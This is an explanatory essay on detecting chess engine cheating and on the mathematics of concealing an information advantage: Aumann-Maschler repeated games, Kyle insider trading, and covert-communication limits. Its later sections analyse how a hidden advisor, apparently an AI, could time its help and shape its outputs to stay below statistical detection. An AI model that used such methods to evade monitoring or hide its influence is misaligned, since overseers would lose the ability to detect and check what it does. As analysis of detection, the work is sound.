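Oxera's *Computer move?* gives a z-score of 4.5, or about one chance in 300,000, as the threshold for suspicion in chess. FIDE accepts a score of 2.5 if there is also evidence from the tournament hall, according to *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation* (Regan, 2024).

Regan explains the high threshold using a score of 3.54, which an honest player would reach about one time in 5,000. He estimates that 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 10,000 players cheat in person, and 1 in 50 to 1 in 200 cheat online. If every cheat scored that high, the odds that a player with this score had cheated would be at most 1 to 1 in person and at least 25 to 1 online.

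A wrong baseline would make such calculations unreliable. Oxera describes a 2015 study of 120,000 games played before 2005, in which Regan's method would have marked at least 92 players as suspicious. Oxera considers engine use nearly impossible at that time. That is a little too confident, since an amateur's victory at a German tournament in 1999 had already raised suspicions of help from the engine Fritz. Still, few of the 92 can have been cheating. If the study used the 4.5 threshold and the model were accurate, chance alone would have flagged about one player.

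The right threshold also depends on how cheats behave. If most use an engine for nearly every move, they will score far above honest players. Careful cheats will score only slightly above normal, so most people near the threshold may be honest players who played unusually well.

### One or two moves at the right moment

A careful cheat might need only a little help. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, Keren (2026) had two copies of the engine Stockfish play each other at a strength of 1500, while a third copy, at 3190, could choose a limited number of moves for White. Keren counted a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and averaged each result over a million games. Without help, White scored 0.51.

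| Moves the stronger engine could choose | Chosen at random | Chosen when the gain passed a fixed threshold | Chosen by comparing the gain with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.512 | 0.656 | 0.705 |
| 2 | 0.533 | 0.762 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.553 | 0.838 | – |
| 4 | 0.570 | 0.907 | – |
| 5 | 0.585 | – | – |

One well-chosen move was worth far more than five random ones. The best method compared the benefit of helping immediately with the benefit of saving the help for later. At each turn, the program estimated U, the amount by which the stronger engine's move would raise White's expected final score if White then played unaided. It also estimated V, the gain from the best opportunity likely to come later, using records of 100,000 games. It helped if

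U ≥ V + θ

where θ is a small margin that Keren tuned by experiment. Suppose a better move would add 0.15 to White's expected score. If the program expects a later chance to add 0.25, it waits. If it expects only 0.05, it uses its help now. With two moves available, it also takes into account that it can still use the second after the first.

The advice was therefore valuable mainly because of its timing. The stronger engine monitored the whole game and could estimate when White was about to make a serious mistake. A player who had to decide when to ask for help might miss many of those moments, and so might an owner who consulted an advisor only about decisions that already looked important.

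Keren's figures probably overstate the benefit to people, who are worse than engines at turning a good position into a win. When White's position at move 30 was worth about 0.75 by Keren's measure, the 1500-strength engine scored an average of 0.81 from there, but humans with similar ratings averaged 0.64. Allowing for this, Keren estimates that one well-chosen move would raise a human's score to about 0.63.

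The former world champion Viswanathan Anand gave a higher estimate for a smaller hint. He said one yes-or-no answer per game, about whether a sacrifice would work, could be worth 150 rating points. A player with that advantage would score about 0.70 points per game against an otherwise equal opponent. Regan thought Anand's estimate was reliable and said his own usual methods could almost never catch an isolated move.

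### How many assisted moves a test can catch

Turk and Polson, whose running test of chess matches was described earlier, also measured how detection depends on the number of assisted moves. They simulated a player who got help after the hardest positions and otherwise played honestly. Each match had 40 games, with 40 moves by the player in each.

By the end of the match, the test had almost no chance of detecting a player with five or fewer assisted moves per game. It caught 15% of players with eight assisted moves per game, 79% of those with twelve and all of those with twenty. Turk and Polson warn that passing such a test is not evidence of innocence.

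Their test looks for good moves that follow difficult positions, a pattern a z-score can miss. For example, a player could use an engine in the hardest positions and deliberately play weaker moves in easy ones. If the two effects balance exactly, the player's number of engine matches and average error size will both be normal.

Turk and Polson created such players by rearranging the quality of the moves in simulated honest games, while leaving the difficulty of the positions unchanged. In games at the level of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, the z-score was −1.05 both before and after the rearrangement. Using the z-score to pick the rearranged game from a pair of one honest and one rearranged game worked no better than guessing.

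The new measure multiplies the quality of each move by

½ × (difficulty of the previous position − difficulty of the next position)

and adds up the results. If the difficulty falls from 9 before a move to 1 after it, the move's quality counts four times in the player's total. If the difficulty rises from 1 to 9, the quality counts minus four times. Players whose best moves tend to come just after difficulty peaks therefore get a high total, even if their average move is ordinary.

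This measure picked the rearranged game about 75% of the time. Over a 40-game match, the running test caught 61% of these players and flagged 0.3% of honest ones. The running test did badly against cheats who got slight help on every move, but a z-score catches them easily. Turk and Polson therefore recommend using both.

However, the simulation favours their measure because it assumes that a cheat's good moves come one turn *after* the hard positions, to represent the delay in consulting an engine. A real player who was stuck would be more likely to get help with the hard position itself. The positive and negative terms would then tend to cancel, and the measure might miss the pattern.

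Regan has suggested another way to catch someone who cheats on only a few moves. Suppose an official can list the ten moves that mattered most, and each offered four equally good choices. An honest player would match the engine on any one of them a quarter of the time, but on all ten only about once in a million. The official has to choose the moves without knowing which ones matched, or the calculation is invalid. Regan had not yet tested the idea when Goldowsky interviewed him.

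### Checking the results as well as the moves

Keren's player gained a great deal from two engine moves per game, and Turk and Polson's test could hardly detect five. These findings suggest that two well-timed engine moves per game might escape a test of moves and still win many games, although the extra wins would also be evidence of outside help.

In 40 games as White, Keren's unaided engine would score about 20.6 points on average. With two assisted moves per game, it would score about 32.9. The standard deviation is at most 3.2 points, so the assisted score would be roughly four standard deviations above the unaided average. An unaided player would do that well only about once in 30,000 such series, so an observer would have good reason to be suspicious from the scores alone.

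This comparison is only rough because the two simulations differ so much. Keren's players were engines playing real chess at amateur strength. Turk and Polson generated numbers to represent the difficulty of positions and the quality of moves, without playing any games, and their cheats used a different rule to decide when to get help.

A less ambitious cheat would be much harder to catch from results. Keren's estimate for humans is an average score of 0.63 per game with one assisted move. At that rate, the player would score about 25 points in 40 games, only one and a half standard deviations above the baseline, and would need around 280 games to reach four.

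A rising rating would also start to hide the improvement, as Rosenthal noted about players who cheat steadily. A player who regularly scored 0.82 against equals would gain more than 250 rating points. But the player's unaided moves would be no better than before, so most of those moves would probably look too weak for the new rating. A rival who compared the moves with the rating might notice the mismatch, even if neither looked strange alone.

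### Giving engine help to real players

Experiments with people suggest that a little help is less useful, and suspicion less reliable, than the simulations might imply. In a trial supported by the chess-training company Chessable, 24 Spanish players rated 2100 to 2500 played short online matches. One group had no help, a second could use an engine throughout, and a third could ask three times per game for the engine's best move and its evaluation of the position.

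*Cheating in Online Chess (Part II)*, by Laiz Ibáñez and Sánchez García, reports that the players with unlimited engine help won every game except one, which was a draw. Those with three consultations did not feel they had a sizeable advantage. They found the engine's evaluation more useful than its suggested move, which could be confusing without the moves meant to follow it. Some saved their consultations because they suspected that their opponents had help too. They all expected to use the help much better after 200 or 300 games of practice.

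Only one unaided player suspected an opponent of using an engine, but this is weak evidence that the help was hard to notice. *Cheating in Online Chess (Part 1)* (Sánchez García and Laiz Ibáñez) explains that the unaided players assumed researchers would treat everyone alike and would not deceive them. They also didn't know their opponents' exact ratings, so they had only a vague idea of how well those opponents should play.

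David Smerdon, a grandmaster and economist at the University of Queensland, gave players more reason to be suspicious. He and a student ran a 56-game tournament in which everyone knew that some players would receive engine moves at critical moments. According to von Hippel's *The Intricacies of Detecting Chess Cheaters*, a correct accusation earned a point, a false one lost a point, and a cheat lost 1.5 points for each correct accusation by an opponent. Prize money depended on players' final scores.

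According to Pinhata, in *People Overestimate Their Ability To Catch Cheaters, Chess Grandmaster And Researcher Reveals*, 69% of the accusations were correct. Players were no more suspicious of opponents who had played more engine moves. They were most likely to accuse someone after making many mistakes themselves. Smerdon then showed games from the tournament to thousands of people online, who could analyse them with an engine but judged correctly only about 54% of the time.

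The players who received help also played worse on their other moves. Smerdon thinks they were distracted and felt a bit guilty. Keren's engines had no such problem, which is another reason to treat his figures as an upper limit for people. Smerdon accepts that cheats might improve with practice.

### Rausis and Niemann

Igors Rausis, a grandmaster rated about 2500, climbed to almost 2700 over six years and was among the world's top 100 players at age 58. His rise caused widespread speculation (McGourty, 2019, *GM Igors Rausis allegedly caught cheating*). But Rausis had an explanation that anyone could check. He entered weak tournaments and gained about 0.8 points for each win against players rated more than 400 points below him.

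ChessBase India (2019) reports that he gained 17.3 points this way in one month, which would take about 22 wins. If draws were impossible, a player who deserved his rating might win 22 such games in a row as often as one time in six. He could therefore easily defend a good month, but a six-year climb at his age was much harder to explain.

Rausis kept playing despite doubts about his results until someone caught him with a phone in a toilet in July 2019, at a Strasbourg tournament with a first prize of only €1,000. FIDE's *Ethics Commission convenes in Lausanne, Switzerland* (2020) says that Regan testified about Rausis's games from October 2014 to April 2019. Rausis admitted cheating at Strasbourg and on three earlier occasions, and FIDE banned him for six years.

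Physical evidence can be enough to ban a player without proof that he gained an advantage. FIDE's commission later found that another grandmaster, Kirill Shevchenko, had hidden a phone in a toilet at the 2024 Spanish Team Championship. It could not be certain that he had used the phone to gain an unfair advantage, but it banned him for three years, with one year suspended, according to ChessBase's *Ethics Commission sanctions Kirill Shevchenko with a ban of three years* (2025).

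The best-known dispute began in September 2022, when Carlsen, then world champion, lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann and withdrew from the tournament. Carlsen later said that Niemann had cheated more, and more recently, than he had publicly admitted. Niemann had admitted to cheating in online games when he was younger, but denied cheating in person. Nobody has shown, with physical evidence or otherwise, that he cheated against Carlsen. Niemann sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million, and the dispute with Chess.com ended in 2023.

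Regan's system did not find that Niemann had probably cheated in the game. Oxera points out that this result could not rule out a hint or two, which might be all a player of his strength would need. His rapid rise from 2465 to about 2700 was also hard to interpret, because young players improve quickly and many kept training during the pandemic while their official ratings stayed frozen. Regan says the controversy exposed a lack of thorough studies of how young players' ratings normally develop, so Niemann's accusers had no reliable baseline for judging how unusual his rise was.

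## What disguise costs: models of a player who must not reveal what he knows

The chess tests measure how often a cheat would be caught if his behaviour were fixed. But an owner who expects rivals to watch will change its behaviour, and a clever rival will allow for that. The mathematicians Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler studied this problem in the 1960s, in reports to the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). In their model, two players repeatedly play the same zero-sum game, in which whatever one player gains, the other loses. Only one of them knows which game it is, and the other has to work it out by watching.

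### Two bridges

*Repeated Games with Incomplete Information* (Renault, 2018) includes a game that can be pictured as a series of raids on two bridges. Only one bridge matters to the rival's supply system, and it is the same one throughout the war. The owner's advisor has worked out which one it is, while the rival at first thinks each is equally likely. Every night the owner attacks one bridge and the rival defends one. The owner scores a point by attacking the important bridge while it is undefended.

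| | Rival defends south | Rival defends north |
|---|---|---|
| Owner attacks north | 1 if the north bridge matters, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Owner attacks south | 0 | 1 if the south bridge matters, otherwise 0 |

Each morning the rival learns which bridge the owner attacked, but neither side's score comes out until the end of the war.

If the war lasts one night, the owner should attack the important bridge. The rival will be defending the other bridge half the time, so the owner scores 1/2 on average. But if the war continues, the rival now knows which bridge to defend and the owner never scores again.

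An owner with no advisor would toss a coin to choose a bridge. The owner would pick the important one half the time and find it undefended half of those times, for an average score of 1/4 a night. An owner with an advisor can also toss a coin, and the rival then learns nothing from the choice. Aumann and Maschler's theorem implies that in a very long war no other plan does noticeably better. The advisor therefore adds almost nothing to the owner's average score, because acting on the secret would give it away.

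### The smallest concave function

Let p be the probability the rival gives to the north bridge being the important one. Suppose the owner ignores its secret and plays as well as it can. The average score it can guarantee is the non-revealing value, u(p). In the bridge game, the owner attacks north with probability 1 − p. If the rival defends south, the average score is p × (1 − p), and if the rival defends north it is (1 − p) × p, so

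u(p) = p(1 − p)

With p = 1/2, that is 1/4.

The owner can also release some information before it starts ignoring the secret. If its choices depend partly on what it knows, the rival's belief will move. The owner can control how far, but the possible new beliefs must average to the old one. If the rival's belief starts at 1/2, the owner can move it to 3/4 half the time and to 1/4 the other half, but not to 3/4 every time.

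On a graph of u, releasing information in this way means drawing a straight line between two points on the curve and reading its height at p. The greatest heights the owner can reach this way form the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, where concave means that the graph never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. Aumann and Maschler proved that this function's value at p is also the long-run value of the game. The graph of the bridge game's u is a single arch, so u is already concave and no such line rises above it.

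Renault's proof that the owner can't do better rests on a limit to how much the rival can learn. The expected sum of the squared changes in the rival's belief is at most p(1 − p), or 1/4 if the rival starts at even odds, however long the game lasts. So on nearly every night of a long war, the rival learns almost nothing from the owner's choice, which means the owner must be choosing almost as if it had no secret.

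### Advice that stays useful after rivals learn it

The result reverses if the 1s in the table become −1s. The owner now sends a convoy along one of two roads each night, and the rival sets an ambush on one of them. An ambush can succeed on only one road, and only the advisor knows which. The owner loses a point if its convoy takes the dangerous road while the rival is waiting there.

Without an advisor, the owner would choose a road at random and lose 1/4 a night on average, but with one it always takes the safe road and loses nothing. The rival soon works out which road is safe but cannot use this knowledge. In the theorem's terms, u(p) = −p(1 − p), which is zero at p = 0 and p = 1 and negative between them. The straight line joining those two endpoints stays at zero, so full revelation is best, and the advisor saves the owner 1/4 a night for as long as the war lasts.

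An owner might therefore use its advisor quite freely to find and repair its own weaknesses, since rivals can't undo the repairs by learning of them. IBM's cipher still resisted differential cryptanalysis after the attack became public. Advice about a rival's weaknesses loses its value much faster, because the rival can repair those weaknesses.

### A clue that is wrong a quarter of the time

In Renault's most surprising example, the owner should reveal part of its secret. The owner chooses a row, the rival chooses a column, and the numbers are the owner's gains.

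| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| State A, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| State B, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| State B, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The rival again starts out believing the two states are equally likely. If the owner ignores the secret, the rival can always play Right, where the gains and losses average zero in either row. If the owner reveals the secret, the rival plays Middle in state A and Left in state B, and the owner again gets nothing.

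But the owner can toss a weighted coin at the start. In state A it picks the top row with probability 3/4, and in state B with probability 1/4. It then plays that row for the rest of the game. A rival who sees the top row will put the chance of state A at 3/4. At that belief, the rival's choices cost it, on average:

- Left: 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 0 = 3
- Middle: 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 4 = 1
- Right: 3/4 × 2 + 1/4 × (−2) = 1

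The rival can't hold the owner below 1. The same is true after the bottom row, with Left and Middle exchanged. The owner also can't do better than 1 in the long run, because u is zero at p = 0, 1/2 and 1 and peaks at 1 when p is 1/4 or 3/4, so the line between the peaks has a height of 1 at the starting belief.

The partial clue works because it makes the rival confident enough that Right no longer breaks even, but leaves enough doubt to make Middle risky. The owner must toss the coin only once. If the owner tossed it again every night, the rival could count how often the top row appeared, and after about eight nights the evidence for the true state would typically reach 100 to 1. Fresh noise in each decision may therefore hide less than the owner expects, because the noise averages out.

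### When to use the secret

In a short war, the owner can keep some of its advantage by attacking the bridges at random until the last night and then using what it knows. For wars of up to three nights, working backwards from the end shows that no plan has a higher average score.

| Length of the war | Average total without the advisor | Average total with it | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 night | 0.25 | 0.50 | 100% |
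| 2 nights | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 3 nights | 0.75 | 1.00 | 33% |

In longer wars the owner can gain a little more by other methods, but Renault's bound implies that the advisor adds at most the square root of T points to the total in a war of T nights. Over 10,000 nights, that is at most 100 points on top of the 2,500 an owner without an advisor would expect, or 4%.

Saving the secret for the last night only works if the owner knows when that will be. Suppose instead that the war is equally likely to end after each night it reaches. Attacking the important bridge now is worth 1/2 tonight and nothing afterwards. Tossing a coin every night hides the secret and is worth 1/4 for each night the war is expected to last. The coin toss is the better of these two plans if the owner expects the war to last more than two nights, counting tonight.

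The owner has no need to hold back if one use would end the contest, because it doesn't matter what a beaten rival learns. This is the position of an owner whose advisor can deliver a decisive strategic advantage in a single step. It still has to choose the moment, much as Keren's chess program had to choose when to spend its one strong move. Suppose the prize grows by a fraction g each year, perhaps because the owner's preparations improve, and the chance that the secret gets out within the year is h. Waiting a year is worthwhile if

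(1 − h) × (1 + g) > 1

If ten people know the secret, each with the 1% yearly chance of revealing it assumed earlier, and the prize grows by 10% a year, the product is 0.995, just below 1, so the owner should act now. If only five people know, the product is 1.046 and the owner should wait. With 500 people, almost no rate of growth would justify a delay.

This calculation assumes the owner is right that the use will be decisive. An owner who strikes too early gets one night's score and then faces a rival who knows what to defend. Commanders with access to Ultra usually had to assume that the war would go on.

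### An informed trader among random orders

In the bridge game, the rival sees exactly what the owner does. Share traders are harder to watch because dealers receive everyone's orders mixed together. Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*, worked out how much an informed trader can earn by hiding among other traders' orders.

His simplest model has one round of trading. The share's true value v is normally distributed around a starting price p₀, with standard deviation σᵥ. Only the insider knows v. Other people place random orders totaling u, which has mean zero and standard deviation σᵤ. The insider orders x shares, where a negative number means selling. Dealers called market makers see only the total, x + u. Competition makes them break even on average, so they set the price at their best estimate of v given that total.

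Suppose that they raise the price by λ for each share ordered. The insider can expect to pay p₀ + λx, for a profit of

(v − p₀ − λx) × x

This is greatest when

x = (v − p₀) / 2λ

which is half the order that would push the price all the way to v. The insider stops there because each extra share makes all the others more expensive.

The market makers understand this. They know that the insider trades β = 1/2λ shares for every dollar of error in the price, so their best estimate moves with the total order by

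λ = βσᵥ² / (β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²)

Only one pair of positive values satisfies both conditions, β = σᵤ/σᵥ and λ = σᵥ/2σᵤ. The insider's profit for a given v is (v − p₀)²/4λ, and averaging over all values of v gives

expected profit = ½ σᵤσᵥ

If σᵥ is $10 and σᵤ is 1,000 shares, the insider buys 100 shares for every dollar by which the share is underpriced, and makes $5,000 on average. If the share is underpriced by $10, the insider buys 1,000. Buying 2,000 would raise the price by $10 on average, leaving no expected profit.

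The insider's orders vary exactly as much as the random ones, since βσᵥ = σᵤ. If random trading doubles, the insider can double its orders and its profit without revealing any more. In either case, trading halves the market makers' uncertainty about v, measured by its variance.

Kyle also modeled trading that continues throughout a day. The insider then buys a little at a time, and by the close the price has reached v. Spreading the orders doubles the profit, to σᵤσᵥ, where σᵤ now measures the whole day's random orders. The price seems to the market makers to wander without direction until the end. Patience raises the insider's profit, whereas it reduced the owner's advantage in the bridge game to almost nothing. The difference is that the market makers can't tell which orders came from the insider.

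### When the trades become public afterwards

American company officers and directors must report trades in their own company's shares. Huddart, Hughes and Levine (2001), in *Public Disclosure and Dissimulation of Insider Trades*, added such a rule to Kyle's model, so that everyone learns after each round how many shares the insider traded.

Kyle's strategy would now fail after the first round. If the insider always bought 100 shares for each dollar of underpricing, a disclosed purchase of 700 would reveal that the share was underpriced by $7. Instead, the insider adds or subtracts a random number of shares in every order except the last, a practice that Huddart and colleagues call dissimulation. The insider therefore sometimes sells shares it knows are underpriced.

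*Inside Trading, Public Disclosure and Imperfect Competition* (Gong and Liu, 2011) gives formulas for two rounds of trading. Half of the variance in the insider's first order is random, so the order is in the wrong direction one time in four. The random part also moves the price against the insider, and on average it loses a third of what the informed part of that order earns.

The insider accepts this loss to protect its profit in the second round. In equilibrium, every possible first order gives the same expected total profit, since a larger informed order earns more immediately but leaves less to earn later. The insider is therefore willing to choose the size at random. If it stopped randomising, the market makers would notice and could work out exactly what it knows from its orders.

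Huddart and colleagues found that disclosure lowers the insider's profits and moves the price toward the true value faster. Under Gong and Liu's formulas for two rounds, with the same $10 and 1,000 shares per round, an insider who can keep its trades private makes about $8,780 on average. Disclosure reduces that to about $7,070, or 19% less.

The loss grows with the number of rounds. *Kyle Meets Friedman*, by Yan, Yang and colleagues, presents a more general model, which implies that nine tenths of the variance in the first of ten orders is random and that the insider trades in the wrong direction about 40% of the time. If the total amount of random trading stays the same, an insider who discloses its trades earns ½σᵤσᵥ however many rounds there are. That is half of what Kyle's insider earns by trading continuously in private, and no more than it could have earned in a single round. Disclosure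 therefore removes all the extra profit from spreading trades over many rounds, but the insider still earns a substantial amount.

The insider also needs to be the only one who knows. Gong and Liu find that when several insiders share the same information, each hurries to use it before the others do. With three insiders, less than 5% of the information remains private after the first round. If a competitor stole a copy of the advisor, pacing trades might become useless to the owner, because the thief could trade on the same forecasts first.

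### New answers and the secret that lasts

So far the informed player has had only one secret, which rivals gradually learn, but an advisor can answer a new question every day. If the important bridge were chosen independently at random each night, the rival would learn nothing from last night's attack about where to defend tonight. The owner could attack the important bridge every time and average 1/2 indefinitely.

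Yan and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about trading. They show that an insider who keeps receiving information should treat it like income, which can be spent now or saved for later. The insider saves information by adding random trades. It will do this if it expects to learn less in future or is less sure how much it will learn. But if each round brings at least as much new information as the last, the insider uses all its information at once and adds no random trades.

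These results suggest that the owner of an advisor might need much less restraint than the original bridge game implies. However, the owner has the advisor every day, so evidence of it can accumulate. If the rival eventually learns which bridge mattered each night, and the owner always attacked the right one, the odds against luck would pass 100 to 1 in seven nights, because each hit doubles them.

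That discovery wouldn't help the rival within the game, because it still wouldn't know which bridge to defend tonight and tossing a coin would still be its best defence. To benefit from it, the rival would have to change the game, for example by building more bridges, stealing the advisor or attacking the building that houses it. If the advisor keeps giving new answers, the owner therefore needs to hide it only if rivals can respond in these ways. Neither Kyle's model nor Aumann and Maschler's includes such responses.

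A few trading models do include a penalty for the trader. In *Insider and stealth trading with dynamic legal risk* (2026), the threat of prosecution rules out arbitrarily large trades. It also discusses stealth trading, in which insiders favour medium-sized orders that resemble many others. *Impact of heterogenous prior beliefs and disclosed insider trades* (2011) summarises earlier work in which an insider who dislikes risk and must disclose its trades reveals its information slowly. An owner with a lot to lose would probably be more cautious than Kyle's insider, who cares only about average profit.

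### Rivals who suspect nothing

In all of these models, the rival knows from the start that somebody is informed. The market makers know that an insider is trading, and the defender of the bridges knows that the attacker has been told which one is important. Real rivals may not know that anyone is informed. If the defender thought the attacks were random and kept tossing a coin, an attacker who chose the important bridge every night would average 1/2 instead of 1/4, even in a very long war. The German navy blamed radar and traitors for years while the Allies were reading Enigma. The models therefore tend to overstate how much an owner loses by disguising an advisor from a rival who has never considered that there might be one.

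A rival who does suspect can respond with a simple rule. Renault describes one, based on work by David Blackwell and Elon Kohlberg, that holds the owner to the long-run value even if the rival has no idea how the owner makes its choices. In the bridge game, the defender keeps two running averages of what the owner would have scored per night, one assuming the north bridge is the important one and the other assuming the south bridge is. Whenever either average rises above 1/4, the defender protects that bridge more often. But the defender must know what the possible secrets are and what each would be worth, which is difficult for someone facing a superhuman advisor.

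The owner can do better if rivals see its past actions only imperfectly. *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information and Short-Run Players* (Waizmann, 2022) replaces the single patient rival with a series of opponents who each play briefly. The theorem still holds if these opponents can see everything that happened before, but if they can't, the informed player can sometimes earn strictly more. An owner that deals with many customers or small competitors, who rarely share information, is probably closer to the second case than one facing a single intelligence service.

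The theorem also depends on the players' goals. Aumann and Maschler assumed that both care about their average score over the long run. Bar Castellon Koltun, Lehrer and Solan (2025) studied a much wider range of long-run goals and found that the informed player can still guarantee the height of the same concave function. But in some of these games the rival can't limit the informed player to that amount, so the theorem gives only a minimum.

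Rivals usually have secrets too. Renault reports an example by Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir in which each player knows something that the other doesn't. In the long run, the first player can guarantee itself no more than −1/4, and the second can guarantee only that the first gets no more than 0. The rules don't determine where the result falls between those two numbers. An owner in such a contest can't calculate in advance what its advisor is worth, even if it knows every payoff.

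Most contests are also not zero-sum. If an advisor designs a cheaper battery, the owner's competitors lose sales, but their customers gain and so may the competitors' factories. Fewer people have a reason to find out where the design came from and stop it. An owner might even gain by giving up the disguise. A government whose advisor had found a gap in a neighbour's defences could prove it privately and ask for a concession, which might suit both sides better than a war. In a zero-sum game, the owner could never make such an offer, because any agreement that helped one side would hurt the other equally.

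## Whether the advisor could choose advice that leaves no trace

An owner could leave concealment to the advisor by asking it for the most profitable plan whose results would look to rivals like the owner's usual mixture of skill and luck.

Let P be the baseline, which gives the probability of every set of results rivals might see if the owner had no advisor. Let Q give the same probabilities if the owner follows the plan. The advisor then has to

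maximise the expected gain, subject to D(Q‖P) ≤ d

where D measures how far Q is from P, and d is the largest distance the owner will risk.

### Measuring the distance

The usual choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also called relative entropy:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q(x) × log(Q(x)/P(x))

The sum is over every possible set of visible results x. The divergence is the average log evidence against the baseline that a rival will collect if the owner follows the plan. The earlier detection-time table lists this divergence for single calls as c. It is zero only if Q and P are identical, and infinite if the plan could produce a result that has zero probability under the baseline.

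If results are independent, their divergences add up, so n similar calls have n times the divergence of one. Pinsker's inequality then limits what a rival can do with them:

detection rate − false-alarm rate ≤ √(D/2)

This limit applies to every possible test of those results. If the right-hand side is 10 percentage points, a rival who accepts a 1% false alarm rate will catch the owner at most 11% of the time. An alarm would then multiply the odds that the owner has a hidden advisor by at most 11.

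### The square-root law

Engineers have studied a similar problem in radio. Alice wants to send Bob a message without a warden, Willie, noticing that she is transmitting. Willie's receiver picks up random noise even when she is silent. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012) proved that if Alice uses the channel n times, the number of bits she can safely send grows only with √n. If she tries to send more, in the long run either Willie is almost certain to detect her or Bob can't read the message reliably.

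Bash, Goeckel and colleagues (2015) explain in *Hiding Information in Noise* that over n readings, the total power of the noise grows in proportion to n, but its random variation grows only in proportion to √n. The sender, Alice, has to hide her signal within that variation. With four times as many readings she can send only twice as much, so her average rate falls towards zero as n grows.

In the proof, Willie enforces this limit just by measuring the total power he receives. He knows nothing about Alice's code, so even a more intelligent Alice could not design one that escaped him.

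Nobody has proved the square-root law for advice in general, but the analogy is close. Luck corresponds to the noise, and the owner's edge corresponds to the signal. The law has a square root because halving a small signal cuts the divergence to about a quarter, and halving a small edge does the same.

Suppose an owner makes n independent yes-or-no calls and would get each right half the time without the advisor. If the advisor raises that chance by δ, each call adds about 2δ² to the divergence between the advised and unaided records. Pinsker's inequality then limits the rival's advantage in telling the two apart to about δ√n, so an edge of 0.1/√n keeps that advantage within about 10 percentage points.

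| Calls | Edge the owner can hide | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 0.1 |
| 100 | 1 point | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 points | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01 points | 100 |

The inequality slightly understates the exact limits, which are about a quarter higher for long records. Even so, the owner may add only one success in 100 calls, while luck alone typically moves the total by five in either direction.

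An owner who ignored the limit and kept a 1-point edge would be fairly safe at 100 calls. By 10,000 calls, the best test's detection rate would be about 68 percentage points higher than its false-alarm rate, and by 100,000 calls detection would be nearly certain.

### Spending the edge where it pays

The table treats every call as equally valuable, but real decisions vary in value. Suppose 99 of 100 calls are worth $1 million each if correct, and the other is worth $100 million. A 1-point edge on every call earns about $2 million on average. The owner does best by making the edge on each call proportional to its value, with about 10 points on the large call and 0.1 on each of the others. This earns about $10 million on average, and the divergence is the same as before even if the rival knows which call is large.

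If the rival doesn't know, the owner can do far better. Suppose each call has a one in ten chance of being worth $50 million and is otherwise worth $1 million, and the rival sees only whether it was right. The owner could get every large call right and deliberately get some small ones wrong, so that it is right on 4/9 of them. Its overall hit rate is then

1/10 × 1 + 9/10 × 4/9 = 1/2

The record is statistically identical to one made without an advisor, however long it gets. Yet the average gain per call rises from $2.95 million to $5.4 million, and that increase is 83% of what the advisor could add if the owner had nothing to hide.

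The radio theory has the same exception. *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter* (2017) notes that the square-root limit disappears, and Alice can communicate at a constant rate, if a mixture of real signals can look exactly like silence to the warden. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) adds that Bob must still be able to tell some of the signals apart. For the owner, the results must therefore look the same to rivals but be worth different amounts.

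The same work describes a warden who raises the alarm only when a reading passes a fixed threshold that Alice knows, which again lets her transmit at a constant rate. A regulator who always investigated returns above a published figure would give the owner a similar opportunity.

Gains that rivals can't see, such as avoided losses, don't add to the divergence, so the advisor should recommend all of them. But rivals can notice privately saved money when the owner spends it, and if the owner always has more to spend than its known income would explain, they have a new kind of evidence.

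### A rival who doesn't know the baseline

So far the rival has known exactly how well the owner would do without help. Suppose instead that the unaided hit rate could be anywhere from 50% to 55%, with every value equally likely. An endless record would reveal the owner's actual hit rate, but not how much of it came from the advisor. If the advisor added half a point to the unaided rate, the best test would have an advantage of at most 10 points. Over a million calls, that half point would give the owner 5,000 extra successes, compared with 100 when the rival knew the unaided rate.

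Early work on radio found something similar when Willie didn't know the noise level, but exaggerated the benefit to Alice. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (He, Yan and colleagues, 2016) points out that this work assumed the noise was at the worst level for Willie. If the noise could be anywhere from half to twice its nominal power, the old method would let Alice's signal reach Willie at 1.5 times the nominal power. The paper instead averages over all the possible noise levels. By its formula, keeping Willie's average advantage within 10 points limits the signal to about 0.07 times the nominal power, roughly a twentieth of what the old method allowed. This limit doesn't shrink as Willie collects more readings, but it falls to zero as Alice's tolerance for risk does.

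A patient warden may also be able to learn the noise level. Sobers, Bash and colleagues (2016), in *Covert Communication in the Presence of an Uninformed Jammer*, describe earlier work in which Willie measures the noise during quiet periods, which brings back the square-root limit. They restore Alice's advantage by adding a jammer that transmits noise at randomly changing power, so Willie's measurements from quiet periods reveal little about the noise when he is trying to detect a transmission. The jammer doesn't need to know whether Alice is transmitting, and the result holds even if Willie uses the best possible detector.

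A rival could likewise measure the owner's unaided hit rate from the years before the owner had the advisor. Staff turnover, a recession or a change of government might act as the jammer by changing that rate unpredictably from year to year.

However, Sobers and colleagues consider only one period in which Alice might transmit, while an owner would want to use its advisor every year. Suppose the unaided hit rate takes a new random value between 50% and 55% each year, and the advisor always adds half a percentage point. The random changes tend to cancel out over time, but the half point doesn't, and after about 33 years it would be twice the standard deviation of the average hit rate. The square-root law therefore applies again, with years in place of calls, but detection would be too slow to be much help to a rival who needs to know this decade.

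### What perfect concealment requires

Research on steganography, the practice of hiding messages in innocent-looking objects such as photographs or letters, has defined what it means to leave no statistical trace. *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography* (Cachin, 2000) measures security by the divergence between ordinary objects and altered ones. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (Wang and Moulin) requires this divergence to be exactly zero, so that no statistical test can reliably detect the message.

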